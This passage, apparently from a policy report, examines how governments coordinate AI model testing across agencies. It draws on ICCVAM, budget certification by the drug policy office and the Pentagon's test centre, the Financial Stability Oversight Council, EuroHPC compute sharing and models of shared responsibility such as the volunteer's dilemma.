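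In 2013 Birnbaum let the regulatory agencies set the committee's agenda. Until then, the host institute had directed the committee's activities through the support centre. She reasoned that regulators have different legal requirements, so they would be more likely to use tests they had asked for. Officials from FDA and EPA became co-chairs, and ICCVAM's *Biennial Progress Report 2012–2013* (2014) described the new approach as "driven by member agency needs and priorities".

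Birnbaum had a practical argument for the change, since regulators were not using many of the tests the committee had already approved. But the change, which did not require Congress to amend the Act, also gave up the main advantage of a separate coordinator, which could propose a test that no regulator had requested and make each regulator explain a refusal.

The FDA now has its own ways of approving new methods. By April 2026 it had made a programme for new drug-testing tools permanent and set up a database of methods it accepts (Cobb 2026, *FDA Releases Retrospective Report on Roadmap to Reduce Animal Testing*). A drug company can check the database without waiting for 15 agencies to reply to a common recommendation. This may well reduce animal testing faster than the committee did. A coordinator can lose influence while regulators make progress on the problem it was meant to solve.

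The committee still exists under provisions in the U.S. Code, and it held a public forum in July 2026. In June, the National Institutes of Health moved the support centre into a new office under its own director (Cobb, 2026). According to the National Toxicology Program's *ICCVAM Public Forum* (2026), the centre's work will continue there. The new office could bring more money and attention, but it coordinates research across the institutes, and regulators will still decide which results to accept.

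### The regulators' case

Regulators have a sound scientific reason for caution, because a test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. ICCVAM found the cell tests of 2008 good enough to help choose a first dose, but too inaccurate to replace animals in deciding how hazardous a chemical is. US regulators accepted a test that uses cattle corneas for detecting severe eye damage in 2008. A year later ICCVAM found it too inaccurate for milder irritation, so a regulator that asked only whether the test was "validated" would have made mistakes.

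A common test can also miss a hazard that arises in only one field. Its designers will concentrate on dangers that many members share, because those justify the cost. They will rarely test for a problem that affects only premature babies, or only aircraft at high altitude.

Every sector differs from the others in some way, so a regulator can always cite its special needs to refuse a common test, even a good one. The ICCVAM Authorization Act comes close to allowing this. A stricter law would require the regulator to identify a hazard or use that the test handles badly and publish evidence for it. An agency with a real objection could do this fairly easily, because it would already have a case or result in mind.

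### One AI model in a hospital and a bank

To combine central and sector testing, a central office could run a *core test* of properties that matter in many fields, and each regulator could add tests for its own field. The EU divides work between its AI Office and national authorities in a similar way. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI model to summarise patients' notes for doctors, and a bank uses the same model to summarise loan applications for credit officers.

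| Test | Run by | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Central testing office | Whether the model invents facts, obeys instructions hidden in a document or reveals one person's records to another |
| Hospital addition | Medical regulator | Whether summaries keep allergies and doses, and cope with doctors' abbreviations |
| Bank addition | Bank supervisor | Whether income figures stay correct, and similar applicants get similar summaries whatever their sex or ethnicity |

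Both regulators care about invented facts, but they can tolerate different error rates. The credit officer compares each summary with payslips before lending, so the bank supervisor accepts one serious error in 100 documents. A doctor on a night shift may act on the summary immediately, so the medical regulator accepts no more than one in 1,000.

If the model makes a serious error in a share p of documents, the chance that it gets through n documents without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, testers need enough clean documents to push this chance down to 5%, which works out at roughly

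n = 3 / p

The bank supervisor therefore needs about 300 documents without a serious error, and the medical regulator needs about 3,000. A single pass mark based on 300 documents would be too lenient for the hospital. A model that made a serious error in one document out of 200, five times the hospital's limit, would still pass 22% of the time.

The central office could avoid this by testing the model on 3,000 documents and publishing the number of errors without declaring the model safe or unsafe. Each regulator would then apply its own limit to the same results. The medical regulator would still need to check whether hospital notes are harder for the model than the documents in the core test, which it could do with 300 anonymised notes. Several errors in that sample would justify a full test on hospital notes. If the model made no errors, the regulator could rule out an error rate much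 above one in 100, but could not prove that the model meets the stricter limit, so a cautious regulator might want to test more notes.

Sharing the core test saves more staff time when more regulators use it. Suppose the core takes 60 days of staff time, the hospital addition 25 and the bank addition 15. Two regulators working separately would spend 160 days, because each would build and run its own core. Sharing it would cut the total to 100. Five regulators would save 240 days by sharing, and would save that time again whenever the developer released a new version that needed testing. The saving disappears if every regulator repeats the core to protect itself.

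A law could discourage that repetition by requiring each regulator to use the core results unless it published, by a deadline, the type of document or error that the core test had missed. ICCVAM's record suggests that agencies would at least reply. The law could encourage them to rely on the results by treating reasonable use of the core test as evidence that a regulator had met its own duty. That would reduce the risk that makes regulators prefer their own methods, but it would give them less reason to check whether the core test was out of date.

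Someone also has to assign every hazard to one of the lists. If a summary turns 0.5 milligrams into 5, the central office may treat it as a medical error and the medical regulator as a failure of basic accuracy, so each could leave the test to the other.

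## How shared responsibility leaves no one answerable

When two bodies share a job, each may believe the other is doing it. Officials often blame this on unclear responsibility, a phrase that covers three separate problems.

Suppose a city wants to use an AI model to dispatch its ambulances. If no law requires any agency to test the model, the test may never happen. If the law lets three agencies test it, each may hold back, hoping another will pay for the work. Or all three may examine the model and each approve a part of it. When an ambulance then goes to the wrong town, nobody can tell which agency's approval was wrong.

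A legislature can close a gap by assigning the task, but it often gives the task to several agencies. The average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Executive Order 14409 also gave three departments the lead in reviewing frontier models.

### Waiting for another agency to act

Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of waiting as a game. Suppose n agencies could each run a test. If at least one does, every agency gets a benefit b, such as avoiding a public failure. Running the test costs an agency c, which is less than b. Each agency decides without knowing what the others will do.

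A single agency would always run the test, because the benefit exceeds the cost. With several agencies, the most efficient outcome is for exactly one to run it, but Diekmann (1993) notes that they usually cannot reach this outcome without coordinating. If the agencies are identical and cannot coordinate, each runs the test only some of the time. Let q be the probability that an agency does not run it.

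An agency that acts is certain to end up with b − c. An agency that holds back gets b unless all n − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, since otherwise every agency would pick the better one:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The test fails to happen only if all n agencies hold back, and the chance of that is

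qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the results when the cost is a fifth of the benefit.

| Agencies able to act | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 28% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 16% | 16.7% |

Each additional agency gives the others more reason to hold back, and the chance that none of them runs the test rises towards 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit. With six agencies, two or more run the same test about 52% of the time, which wastes effort. On average each agency gains b − c, the same as if it had always run the test itself.

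Unlike the players in the model, officials at real agencies talk to one another, so they rarely have to choose without knowing what the others will do. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes a group of career officials from across the government who had met regularly over lunch for 25 years to compare problems. In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994), players who can watch each other have to decide how long to wait before volunteering, and the delay itself leaves them worse off. If a developer plans to release an AI model on a fixed date, testing it late may be nearly as bad as not testing it.

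Testing also costs some agencies more than others. The NSA already employs people who can judge a model's hacking skills, while a bank supervisor would have to hire them. The agency that can test at the lowest cost is then the obvious one to act, if the others know which agency that is. Fear of blame discourages testing, because an agency that tests a model and misses a flaw may be blamed more than one that never tested it.

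Whether agencies share the cost of the work also matters. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often when only one of several volunteers has to do the job, but can be more likely to act when the volunteers share the cost. Experiments have not confirmed the prediction that larger groups fail more often, and *Let George Do It* notes that large groups have often overcome problems of this kind. The 14.5% is therefore not a forecast for any real set of agencies. The model does show why it helps to name one agency in advance, because an agency that knows nobody else will run the test has a clear reason to run it.

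### The case for overlap

Some overlap is useful. The political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely because other parts of the aircraft could compensate. Landau thought organisations needed spare parts too. He warned that nobody could detect errors in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

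Suppose three testers each miss 30% of a model's faults, and a fault that one misses is no harder than usual for the others to find. Then about 27 of every 1,000 faults (0.3³, or 2.7%) would escape all three, compared with 300 for a single tester.

This result depends on the testers' mistakes being independent, which is unlikely if they share tools. Suppose all three use the same benchmark, and it cannot detect 200 of the 1,000 faults. Each tester also independently misses 100 of the other 800, so each still misses 30% overall. All three miss the 200 undetectable faults and about two of the others, so about 202 faults go undetected instead of 27.

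The shared core test that saved so much staff time in the hospital and bank example has the same weakness. Regulators could keep part of the saving if they shared computers and access to the model but wrote their own questions. They would still share some blind spots if they hired the same contractor, or if the developer gave them all the same restricted version of the model.

Overlap can also affect how hard each tester works. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier studies treated agencies' behaviour as fixed. In his model, a political principal such as Congress decides how many agencies get a task. The agencies then choose their own effort, and they may want different policies from the principal. An agency that expects others to catch a fault can avoid the effort of looking for it. However, Freeman and Rossi take the model to show that overlap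 can be efficient when the agencies' aims differ from the principal's.

Only severe shirking would cancel the benefit of three independent testers. Each would have to miss more than 67% of faults before the three together did worse than one careful tester who misses 30%. Much less shirking is enough when the testers share the benchmark. If each misses half of the 800 detectable faults, 100 get past all three. With the 200 that the benchmark cannot detect, the total is 300, as many as one careful tester would have missed alone.

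### When many officials share a decision

Even when every agency does its part, it may be hard to say who is responsible for a bad result. Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, so none is clearly responsible for the outcome.

When something goes wrong, people usually blame either the person at the top or the whole group. Thompson argued that both answers distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may have had no way of knowing about the mistake, and blaming everyone obscures which official made it. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by whether their action or failure to act helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted freely and knew the relevant facts.

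Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem. In a *responsibility void*, people together cause an outcome for which none of them is responsible. With *fragmented responsibility*, several people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility in the ambulance case would be fragmented if one official set the pass mark too low, another tested only city addresses, and a third signed the approval without reading the report. There would be a void if all three had worked carefully and the fault came from an interaction that none of them could have foreseen.

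Fragmented responsibility is easier to deal with only if someone recorded who did what. Outsiders have only a list of officials who weighed in on the White House's first response to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the list does not show who made the decision.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is an example of regulators coordinating themselves. Before the 2008 financial crisis, each US financial regulator watched its own part of the industry, and some large companies that were not banks escaped supervision. Congress created the council in 2010 to look for risks to the whole financial system but, as Freeman and Rossi note, left most of the existing regulators in place. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council. Eight of the other nine voting members run financial regulators, such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission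 (SEC), and the ninth is an independent insurance expert.

The council's strongest power is to designate a non-bank company whose failure could threaten the financial system. A designated company comes under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules. Designation needs the votes of two thirds of the serving members, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council. The Secretary can therefore block a designation alone, and any four members can block one when all ten seats are filled. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and all four designations had ended by late 2018.

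| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council released it after it sold most of its lending business |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council released it after it had become smaller |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council released it after a review |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge struck down the designation; the government dropped its appeal in 2018 |

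GE Capital's release can count as a success, because the company had become much smaller and simpler, partly to escape the designation. The council lost MetLife's case in court, where the judge found that it had departed from its own guidance and had not considered what designation would cost the company. Prudential had not shrunk as GE Capital had, and the council released it after a change of president brought in a new chair and several new members. New appointments can supply the two-thirds vote needed to release a company.

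Most members also have little reason to use the power. A designation gives the Federal Reserve more work and authority, and may suggest that another regulator had failed. The insurance expert voted against designating both Prudential and MetLife. But the council did close a gap in supervision. Its recorded votes also reduce the problem of many hands, because anyone can see who supported a designation.

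The regulators were slow to coordinate their everyday rules. In 2011, a year after the council's creation, GAO found that seven of the nine regulators it reviewed had no written policies for coordinating them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, cited this finding in its recommendations.

The council can still designate companies. Guidance from 2019 made this harder and a 2023 revision made it easier again, but by January 2025 the council had not designated a fifth company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now chairs the council, so no designation can pass without his vote.

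### Committees that keep agencies divided

Overlapping agencies are hard to merge partly because Congress is divided along similar lines. Freeman and Rossi suggest that committees try to win powers for the agencies they oversee because this helps members deliver benefits to constituents. Members can also take credit for decisions their voters like and blame another committee's agency when things go wrong. In 2009 Collin Peterson, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, insisted that a climate bill let the Agriculture Department, not EPA, certify emission cuts on farms. A year later, Congress rejected proposals to merge the SEC with the agency that regulates futures trading.

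Dividing a task between agencies may also be the only deal lawmakers can reach. Freeman and Rossi use vehicle emissions as an example. EPA alone might write rules too strict for some lawmakers, and the highway safety agency might write rules too lenient for others. Lawmakers can give both a role and expect a result somewhere in between. Merging the agencies later would reopen that deal.

In September 2026 House Democrats were considering creating a select committee on AI if they won the midterm elections, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The panel could study subjects now divided among several committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule one out. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported after the Democrats won in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying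 against the panel to protect their jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Senate Democrats' leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who had taken no position on it.

When Jeffries launched a Democratic commission on AI in December 2025, he made the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee co-chairs because of their positions, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation* (2025). Lofgren is now in line to chair the Science Committee and has named AI as one of her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. This gives her committee a stake in the outcome, whatever she thinks of a select panel.

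Congressional committees already compete over AI investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records a complaint from Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, that its chairman had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive about chips reaching China. Himes considered the committee "uniquely positioned" to ask the questions.

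The division of oversight among congressional committees protects the agencies that share AI testing. In the House, the Science Committee oversees the testing centre at NIST, the Armed Services and Intelligence committees oversee the NSA, and the Homeland Security Committee oversees CISA. A bill to move all testing into one agency would take work from agencies that other committees oversee, and the chairs of those committees could delay it.

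The committee leaders have a reasonable case against a select panel. Their staff already know the agencies, and the Hindustan Times reports that earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps. If the House gave the new panel no power to write bills, the existing committees could ignore its advice.

### Agreements and joint rules

Merging agencies may not end their disputes. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over drug trafficking and immigration work persisted, and that GAO saw a risk of duplicate investigations and even danger to officers. In a response to their article, Biber (2012) expects that governments will always have to choose between combining decisions in one agency and dividing them among several.

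Freeman and Rossi recommend tools to help separate agencies work together. The most common is a *memorandum of understanding*, a written agreement in which agencies divide tasks and set procedures. In a 2009 agreement, the EPA took the lead on energy labels for appliances, and the Energy Department took the lead on a comparable programme for buildings. Each knows which job is its own, so neither has to wait for the other. Under a 1954 agreement between the FDA and the FTC, only one of them will normally act against a particular drug advertiser. This prevents duplicate cases but does not by itself settle which agency must act.

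These agreements resemble contracts, but courts generally cannot enforce them. In 2006 nine federal agencies signed one to speed up approval of power lines on federal land, after Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate the process. It had little effect, and companies still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 changed the lead agencies, set timetables and required a single record of the evidence. The White House took part in the negotiations, which Freeman and Rossi think may help the agreement succeed. But any agency that dislikes such an agreement can block it by refusing to cooperate.

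ACUS recommends that agencies write measures of progress into their agreements, along with expiry dates that force them to review whether an agreement still works. It also wants agencies to publish agreements that affect the public, unless they have good reason not to.

A *joint rule* is more binding. Two agencies write it together, each using its own legal powers, and it has the force of law until they change it through a formal procedure. EPA and the Department of Transportation did this for vehicle fuel efficiency and greenhouse gases, with help from a White House office. ACUS advises agencies to set up joint technical teams for such rules and to work early with the lawyers who may have to defend the rules in court.

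A medical regulator and a central AI testing office could make a joint rule assigning one of them to check that a model's summaries keep the right doses. The rule could set a deadline and require the other body to take over if the first misses it. But both bodies would need the power to make rules, which the US testing centre lacks.

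## Keeping authority through money and shared computers

A coordinator that cannot write binding rules may still have a say over departments' budgets or own something the departments need. The White House drug policy office and the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center judge whether other bodies have asked for enough money. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking controls computing time on the supercomputers it buys for the EU and its member states. By contrast, GSA's monopoly on computer buying, which it lost, depended on departments asking it for permission.

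### Certifying the drug budget

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in 1988 to coordinate federal work on drugs. The federal drug work cost $39 billion in fiscal year 2022 and involved more than a dozen agencies, according to GAO. Most of the money goes to other departments, though the office runs some grant programmes itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role* explains.

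GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) gives the best account of budget certification. It follows the fiscal year 1999 budget from early 1997. The process had four main steps.

1. By 1 July, the office had to tell department heads which drug programmes it wanted in their budgets.
2. Over the summer, agencies sent the office their draft drug budgets. The office replied with letters listing what each budget still needed before it could pass.
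3. In the autumn, departments sent the office their revised budgets, which were also due at the White House budget office (OMB).
4. The office certified each budget as adequate or refused. If it refused, it had to name the programme or amount that would make the budget adequate.

Under the 1988 Act, a department "shall comply" with such a recommendation before submitting its budget to OMB. This formally let the drug office decide the matter, but in practice OMB and the president still set the final figure.

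The office judged the adequacy of budgets loosely. Its analysts asked whether a budget fitted the national drug strategy, covered the programmes the office had requested and followed overall spending trends. Internal memorandums described their judgement as a collective opinion, not a technical analysis. The law required the office to certify programmes, agencies and departments separately, which GAO's *Drug Control* had already called impractical in 1993. For this reason, and because it was short of staff, the office certified mainly whole departments, but this still covered about 93% of the proposed drug budget.

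### The Pentagon's refusal

In the 1999 cycle, the office certified 13 of 14 budgets, including a State Department request that it called only "minimally" adequate. It refused the Pentagon's, the first time a director had used that power, according to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997).

The Pentagon had proposed $809 million for fighting drugs, less than the $848 million it had for 1998. On 24 September 1997 the drug office's director, Barry McCaffrey, asked for another $141 million. More than half was to reduce coca production in the Andes, and the rest was for Mexico, the Caribbean and the National Guard. Defense Secretary William Cohen, who as a senator had helped repeal the Brooks Act, called the request excessive and said his department could not spend more in the Andes until Congress gave it the legal authority.

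McCaffrey refused certification on 6 November and wrote to senior administration and congressional officials the next day. An unnamed official at his office told the Los Angeles Times that the aim was "to make a point" about how serious McCaffrey was (*Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight*). The White House spokesman wanted OMB to settle the disagreement quietly and "not in The Washington Post".

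In mid-December the Pentagon settled with OMB on $883 million, which gave McCaffrey about half the increase he wanted. It also promised to move $15 million of expected savings to the National Guard programme, the only one of the four that had received no new money.

The office's statutory mandate had lapsed on 30 September, five weeks before the refusal. Congress had approved another year of funding for the office but did not renew the mandate until 1998. Departments kept submitting their budgets anyway, so for a short time the office had authority without a mandate, the reverse of hollowing out.

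### Does a rare refusal show deterrence?

A coordinator may seldom refuse budgets because it is so credible that departments correct them in advance, or because it approves weak ones to avoid a fight. Counting refusals can't show which explanation is right, but checking how each budget changed can help. GAO followed four agencies closely.

| Agency | Summer draft | Autumn budget | Decision on the department's budget | President's request |
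|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | About $1.4 billion | About $1.3 billion | Certified | $1.25 billion |
| Customs Service | $844 million | $773 million | Certified | $673 million |
| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | $1.65 billion | $1.4 billion | Certified after the department added $192 million | $1.36 billion |
| Defense Department | None required | $809 million | Refused | $883 million |

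The third case is good evidence of deterrence. The health department's autumn budget left out changes the drug office wanted, so on 9 October the office drafted a letter of refusal asking for at least $450 million more. After two meetings, the department sent OMB an amended budget with about $192 million more for drug programmes. Agency officials told GAO that resubmitting a budget was unusual and a significant concession. This case would not appear in a count of refusals, because the office certified the department's budget about a week later.

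The first two cases look weaker. Both agencies cut their requests between summer and autumn, and the office certified the reduced requests. Its officials said a range of budgets could be adequate if the main programmes were funded. That is reasonable, but it also makes refusals easier to avoid.

Certification did not protect any of these budgets from OMB. All three certified agencies ended up with smaller requests than they had made in the autumn, while the Pentagon's grew. The drug office appealed to OMB and the president for $719 million more across several agencies. It got $100 million and could recommend how to divide it. It put $25 million toward inspection equipment for Customs. Congress later increased all four agencies' budgets.

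The office's threat was therefore real, but its effect depended on OMB and the president. A refusal made the Pentagon defend a low request to people who could overrule it. If they had sided with Cohen, other departments would have had less reason to take the next warning seriously. One budget cycle cannot show how the power has worked since, and the White House might soon stop listening to a director who refused every year.

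Certification also depends on timing and on having a strategy to certify against. The Pentagon normally finished its budget in late December, too late for the drug office to propose changes, so the office had to judge a preliminary version. In 2011 some agencies still complained that the office's guidance arrived too late to affect their first drafts, according to GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy*. A more serious failure came later, and it was the office's own doing rather than a rival department's. GAO found that the office issued no national drug strategy for 2017 or 2018, so it could not certify budgets as the law required.

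The office still checks how well agencies follow its reporting rules. ONDCP's *FY 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2025) gives an agency a medium rating if it falls short on one or two requirements and a low rating if it falls short on more. These ratings show that agencies still have to answer to the office. But they measure only compliance with the reporting rules, which an agency can follow while submitting an inadequate budget.

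### Certifying the Pentagon's test budgets

The Test Resource Management Center applies the same idea within a single department. Congress created it in the defence authorisation act of December 2002 to oversee the ranges, wind tunnels and other facilities where the services test weapons. The services still own most of these facilities. Myers explains in *The Future of DoD Test and Evaluation Resources*, a 2009 article from inside the centre, that the services fund, staff and manage the main sites. Under budget pressure, a service often decided what to close based on its own needs, even when other services used the same range.

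Under the U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center*, each service and defence agency must send its proposed test budget to the centre's director before sending it to the Pentagon's comptroller. By 31 January, the director tells the Secretary of Defense whether the budgets are adequate and give balanced support to the department's long-term testing plan. For fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, the deadline is 31 January 2027.

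This deadline comes very late, because the president normally sends the whole budget to Congress in early February. The director has the best chance of changing a budget in earlier discussions, and refusing to certify it at the deadline mostly puts the disagreement on record. The law originally required the Secretary to tell Congress by 31 March what he would do about any budget the director had not certified. This duty ended on 31 December 2021, although its text remains in the code. The director can still refuse to certify a budget, but the law no longer ensures that anyone outside the department hears about it.

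A 2006 review, the White House's *Test & Evaluation Programs*, records that the centre certified the budgets for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 as adequate and balanced. Two early years say little about how often it has refused since. The review also shows how the centre defined balance:

- balanced, if the proposed budgets addressed more than 80% of the needs in the testing plan;
- balanced but needing improvement, if they addressed 50% to 80%;
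- not balanced, if they addressed less than 50%.

A numerical threshold is harder to dispute than an opinion, but it depends on the list of needs. Suppose a plan lists 100 needs and the budgets address 75. If the next plan leaves out ten of the unmet needs, the same budgets address 75 of 90, or 83%, and count as balanced although spending has not changed. The services help write the plan, so they have some influence over the standard the centre judges them by.

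In 2014 Congress barred the services from expanding, closing or significantly changing their test facilities until they have submitted a business case and the centre's director has approved it. This rule probably gives the centre more authority than the certificate does, because a service that wants to close a range cannot avoid the rule by waiting for the budget season to pass. The National Academies describe the rule more mildly, as a duty to coordinate changes with the centre beforehand, so the services may not always treat it as a veto.

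The centre's approval power can help preserve existing test ranges but cannot create new ones. In 2022 the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the under secretary who supervises the centre prepare a plan to carry out the centre's strategies for testing hypersonic weapons. In its report for fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still called for more open-air range space and better links between ranges. These shortages may mainly reflect a lack of money across the department, but many years of certification have not been enough to close them.

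### How EuroHPC turns money into votes and machine time

EuroHPC's leverage comes from the supercomputers it helps pay for. EU governments founded it through a Council regulation in 2018 and replaced that law in 2021. A 2024 amendment added *AI factories*, which combine supercomputers suited to AI with support for the people using them. The latest amendment, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), adds *AI gigafactories*, much larger sites for developing and running very large AI models. They are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. Every delegation voted for the latest amendment (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, 2026).

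The EU may contribute up to about €4.12 billion to EuroHPC, provided that the participating states contribute at least as much. For a gigafactory, the EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more states must at least match that. A consortium of companies and other organisations pays the rest of the investment and all the running costs. Governments must commit their share before the call for bids opens, so a country cannot wait until it has won a site to decide whether to pay for it.

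Suppose the computing infrastructure costs €3 billion. The EU pays the maximum of €510 million, one country matches it, and the consortium pays the remaining €1.98 billion. Each receives machine time in proportion to its contribution, so the EU and the country get 17% each and the consortium gets 66%.

The EU can give away much of its share of computing time. Public bodies use it free of charge, as do small and growing companies for their own innovation projects. EuroHPC's governing board sets the terms and must step in if some types of user receive far less time than they need. Each host must submit an audit report by 31 January showing how users spent the EU's computing time in the previous year.

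The board's voting rules depend on the decision. Selecting a gigafactory or setting the terms for the EU's time requires the EU's vote and the votes of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of their population. The EU can therefore block these decisions but cannot make them alone.

States vote on decisions about the public body that oversees a particular gigafactory in proportion to the money they have committed to that gigafactory. A decision needs 75% of all votes, and absent members count in the total. Suppose the EU holds half the votes, as it does in the other gigafactory decisions, and two countries provide 80% and 20% of the national money, which gives them 40% and 10% of the votes. The EU and the larger contributor could pass a decision without the smaller one, but nothing could pass without the larger one.

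Public funding also gives governments a few vetoes. The consortium runs the site, but it needs the public body's approval before it changes the gigafactory's strategic purpose, transfers its ultimate ownership or makes access agreements with foreign entities that might raise security concerns. In the €3 billion example, governments would get these vetoes for about a third of the capital cost.

EuroHPC owns the EU-funded part of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure for at least five years. If the consortium then takes over that part, the EU receives its remaining value as computing time. Alternatively, the EU can agree in advance to buy computing time for at least five years instead of owning infrastructure. Both arrangements are more secure than a yearly promise of access, but no one can yet know how consortia will behave when public users and paying customers want to use the machines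 at the same time.

### NAIRR and the Genesis Mission

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has a weaker claim on the computers it uses, because agencies and companies voluntarily contribute much of its computing time. A partner that needs its machines back can offer less the following year. NSF pays for its own contribution from its research budget. In January 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version of NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, but Congress has never funded it on that scale.

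The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a founding statute. Members of Congress introduced it in 2023 and again in 2025, and the House committee vote of June 2026 revived the effort to make NAIRR permanent. NAIRR would still depend on yearly appropriations for money and on partners for much of its capacity.

On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched a possible rival, the Genesis Mission, by executive order. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single research platform. Genesis has no founding statute of its own, but the department already owns some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and can decide how to use them. NSF has to borrow machines of that class from partners.

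There is no public sign that projects or funding have moved from NAIRR to Genesis, and NSF has since launched an operations centre for NAIRR. Genesis also does a somewhat different job from NAIRR, concentrating on the government's own scientific and security priorities.

NAIRR is at risk because the Energy Department, one of its partners, could contribute less machine time if it needed more for Genesis. This would not require anyone to transfer a programme or amend a law. The first signs would be smaller allocations and longer waits for university researchers.

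### When a member leaves the pool

An invented example shows how much authority a coordinator gets from owning part of a pool. Suppose a government pool offers 1,000 units of machine time a month. The coordinator owns 400 units, the army 250, the weather service 200 and the health ministry 150. Members may borrow one another's spare time, and the coordinator requires anyone using its 400 units to have their model tested first.

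The army decides the testing takes too long and leaves with its machines, which shrinks the pool to 750 units. The coordinator's share rises from 40% to 53%, which might give it a majority if votes follow contributions, but it has no more machine time than before.

| What the coordinator may want to do | Can it enforce this? |
|---|---|
| Refuse the army any of its 400 units | Yes |
| Keep requiring tests from the members that use those units | Yes |
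| Make the army test models on its own machines | No |
| Make the weather service replace the lost 250 units | No |
| Keep the army's machines in the pool for a notice period | Only if the army agreed to one and somebody can enforce the agreement |

Since courts rarely enforce such agreements, the coordinator would do better if the members had bought one large machine together. The army could stop using its quarter of the machine, but could not take that quarter away.

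The coordinator's influence over the army also depends on what leaving would cost. Suppose the army owns 250 units and needs 180 in each of nine quiet months and 400 in each of three busy months. In the pool, it lends its 70 spare units in a quiet month and borrows 150 in a busy one. Outside the pool, it would have to buy those 150 units from a cloud company each busy month. At $2,000 per unit, that comes to $900,000 a year. The army has a financial reason to stay if the coordinator's tests cost it less than this in delay and staff time, and it will probably leave if they cost more.

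If the cloud price fell to $1,000, the coordinator's leverage would halve. A member that never needs more time than it owns would lose nothing by leaving, however useful the pool was to everyone else.

### Can rich members simply buy their own?

Departments with money do not need to share computers. They can buy processors or rent them from a cloud company, which lets their engineers choose the hardware and the schedule. The services are the most likely to do this because they have large budgets and good reasons to keep sensitive work on their own machines. A shared pool could end up serving only the departments that cannot afford to leave it, which are also the least able to pay for it.

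EuroHPC deals with this partly by letting national machines join its network. A country can build a supercomputer with its own money and ask for an official EuroHPC seal if the machine performs at least as well as one of EuroHPC's established supercomputers. The country may then offer some machine time to users elsewhere in the EU, but it does not have to. EuroHPC gives up control over the machine but keeps a connection to its owner. EuroHPC can also negotiate framework contracts for scarce components, such as advanced AI processors. Gigafactory consortia may use these contracts for their own purchases, which can help even rich buyers when supplies are short.

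A coordinator can also offer access that cloud companies do not sell. If a central tester such as CAISSI ran unreleased models on its own machines and let departments take part in the tests, a department could not get the same access just by renting processors. But this depends on developers providing the models, and they could offer the army a separate agreement.

Budget certification can constrain departments that shared computers cannot keep in a pool, because even a rich department has to request its money. But the drug office's and the test centre's powers were designed mainly to find budgets that were too small, and an army that wants to leave a pool will request what the coordinator considers too much. A law on shared compute would therefore have to let the coordinator object when a department requests machines that duplicate the pool, and require the finance ministry to answer the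 objection before approving the purchase. The department should be able to win by showing that the pool is too slow or not secure enough. Otherwise, a badly run pool could keep its members only because they had no alternative.

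## Keeping authority through approvals, published findings and careers

Some coordinators that control neither money nor machines can still make much richer bodies wait for them or answer them. A major weapon can't go into full production until the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported on it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes recommendations that the Transportation Secretary must answer within 90 days. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 required most officers to work outside their own service before they could become generals or admirals.

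### The gate before full production

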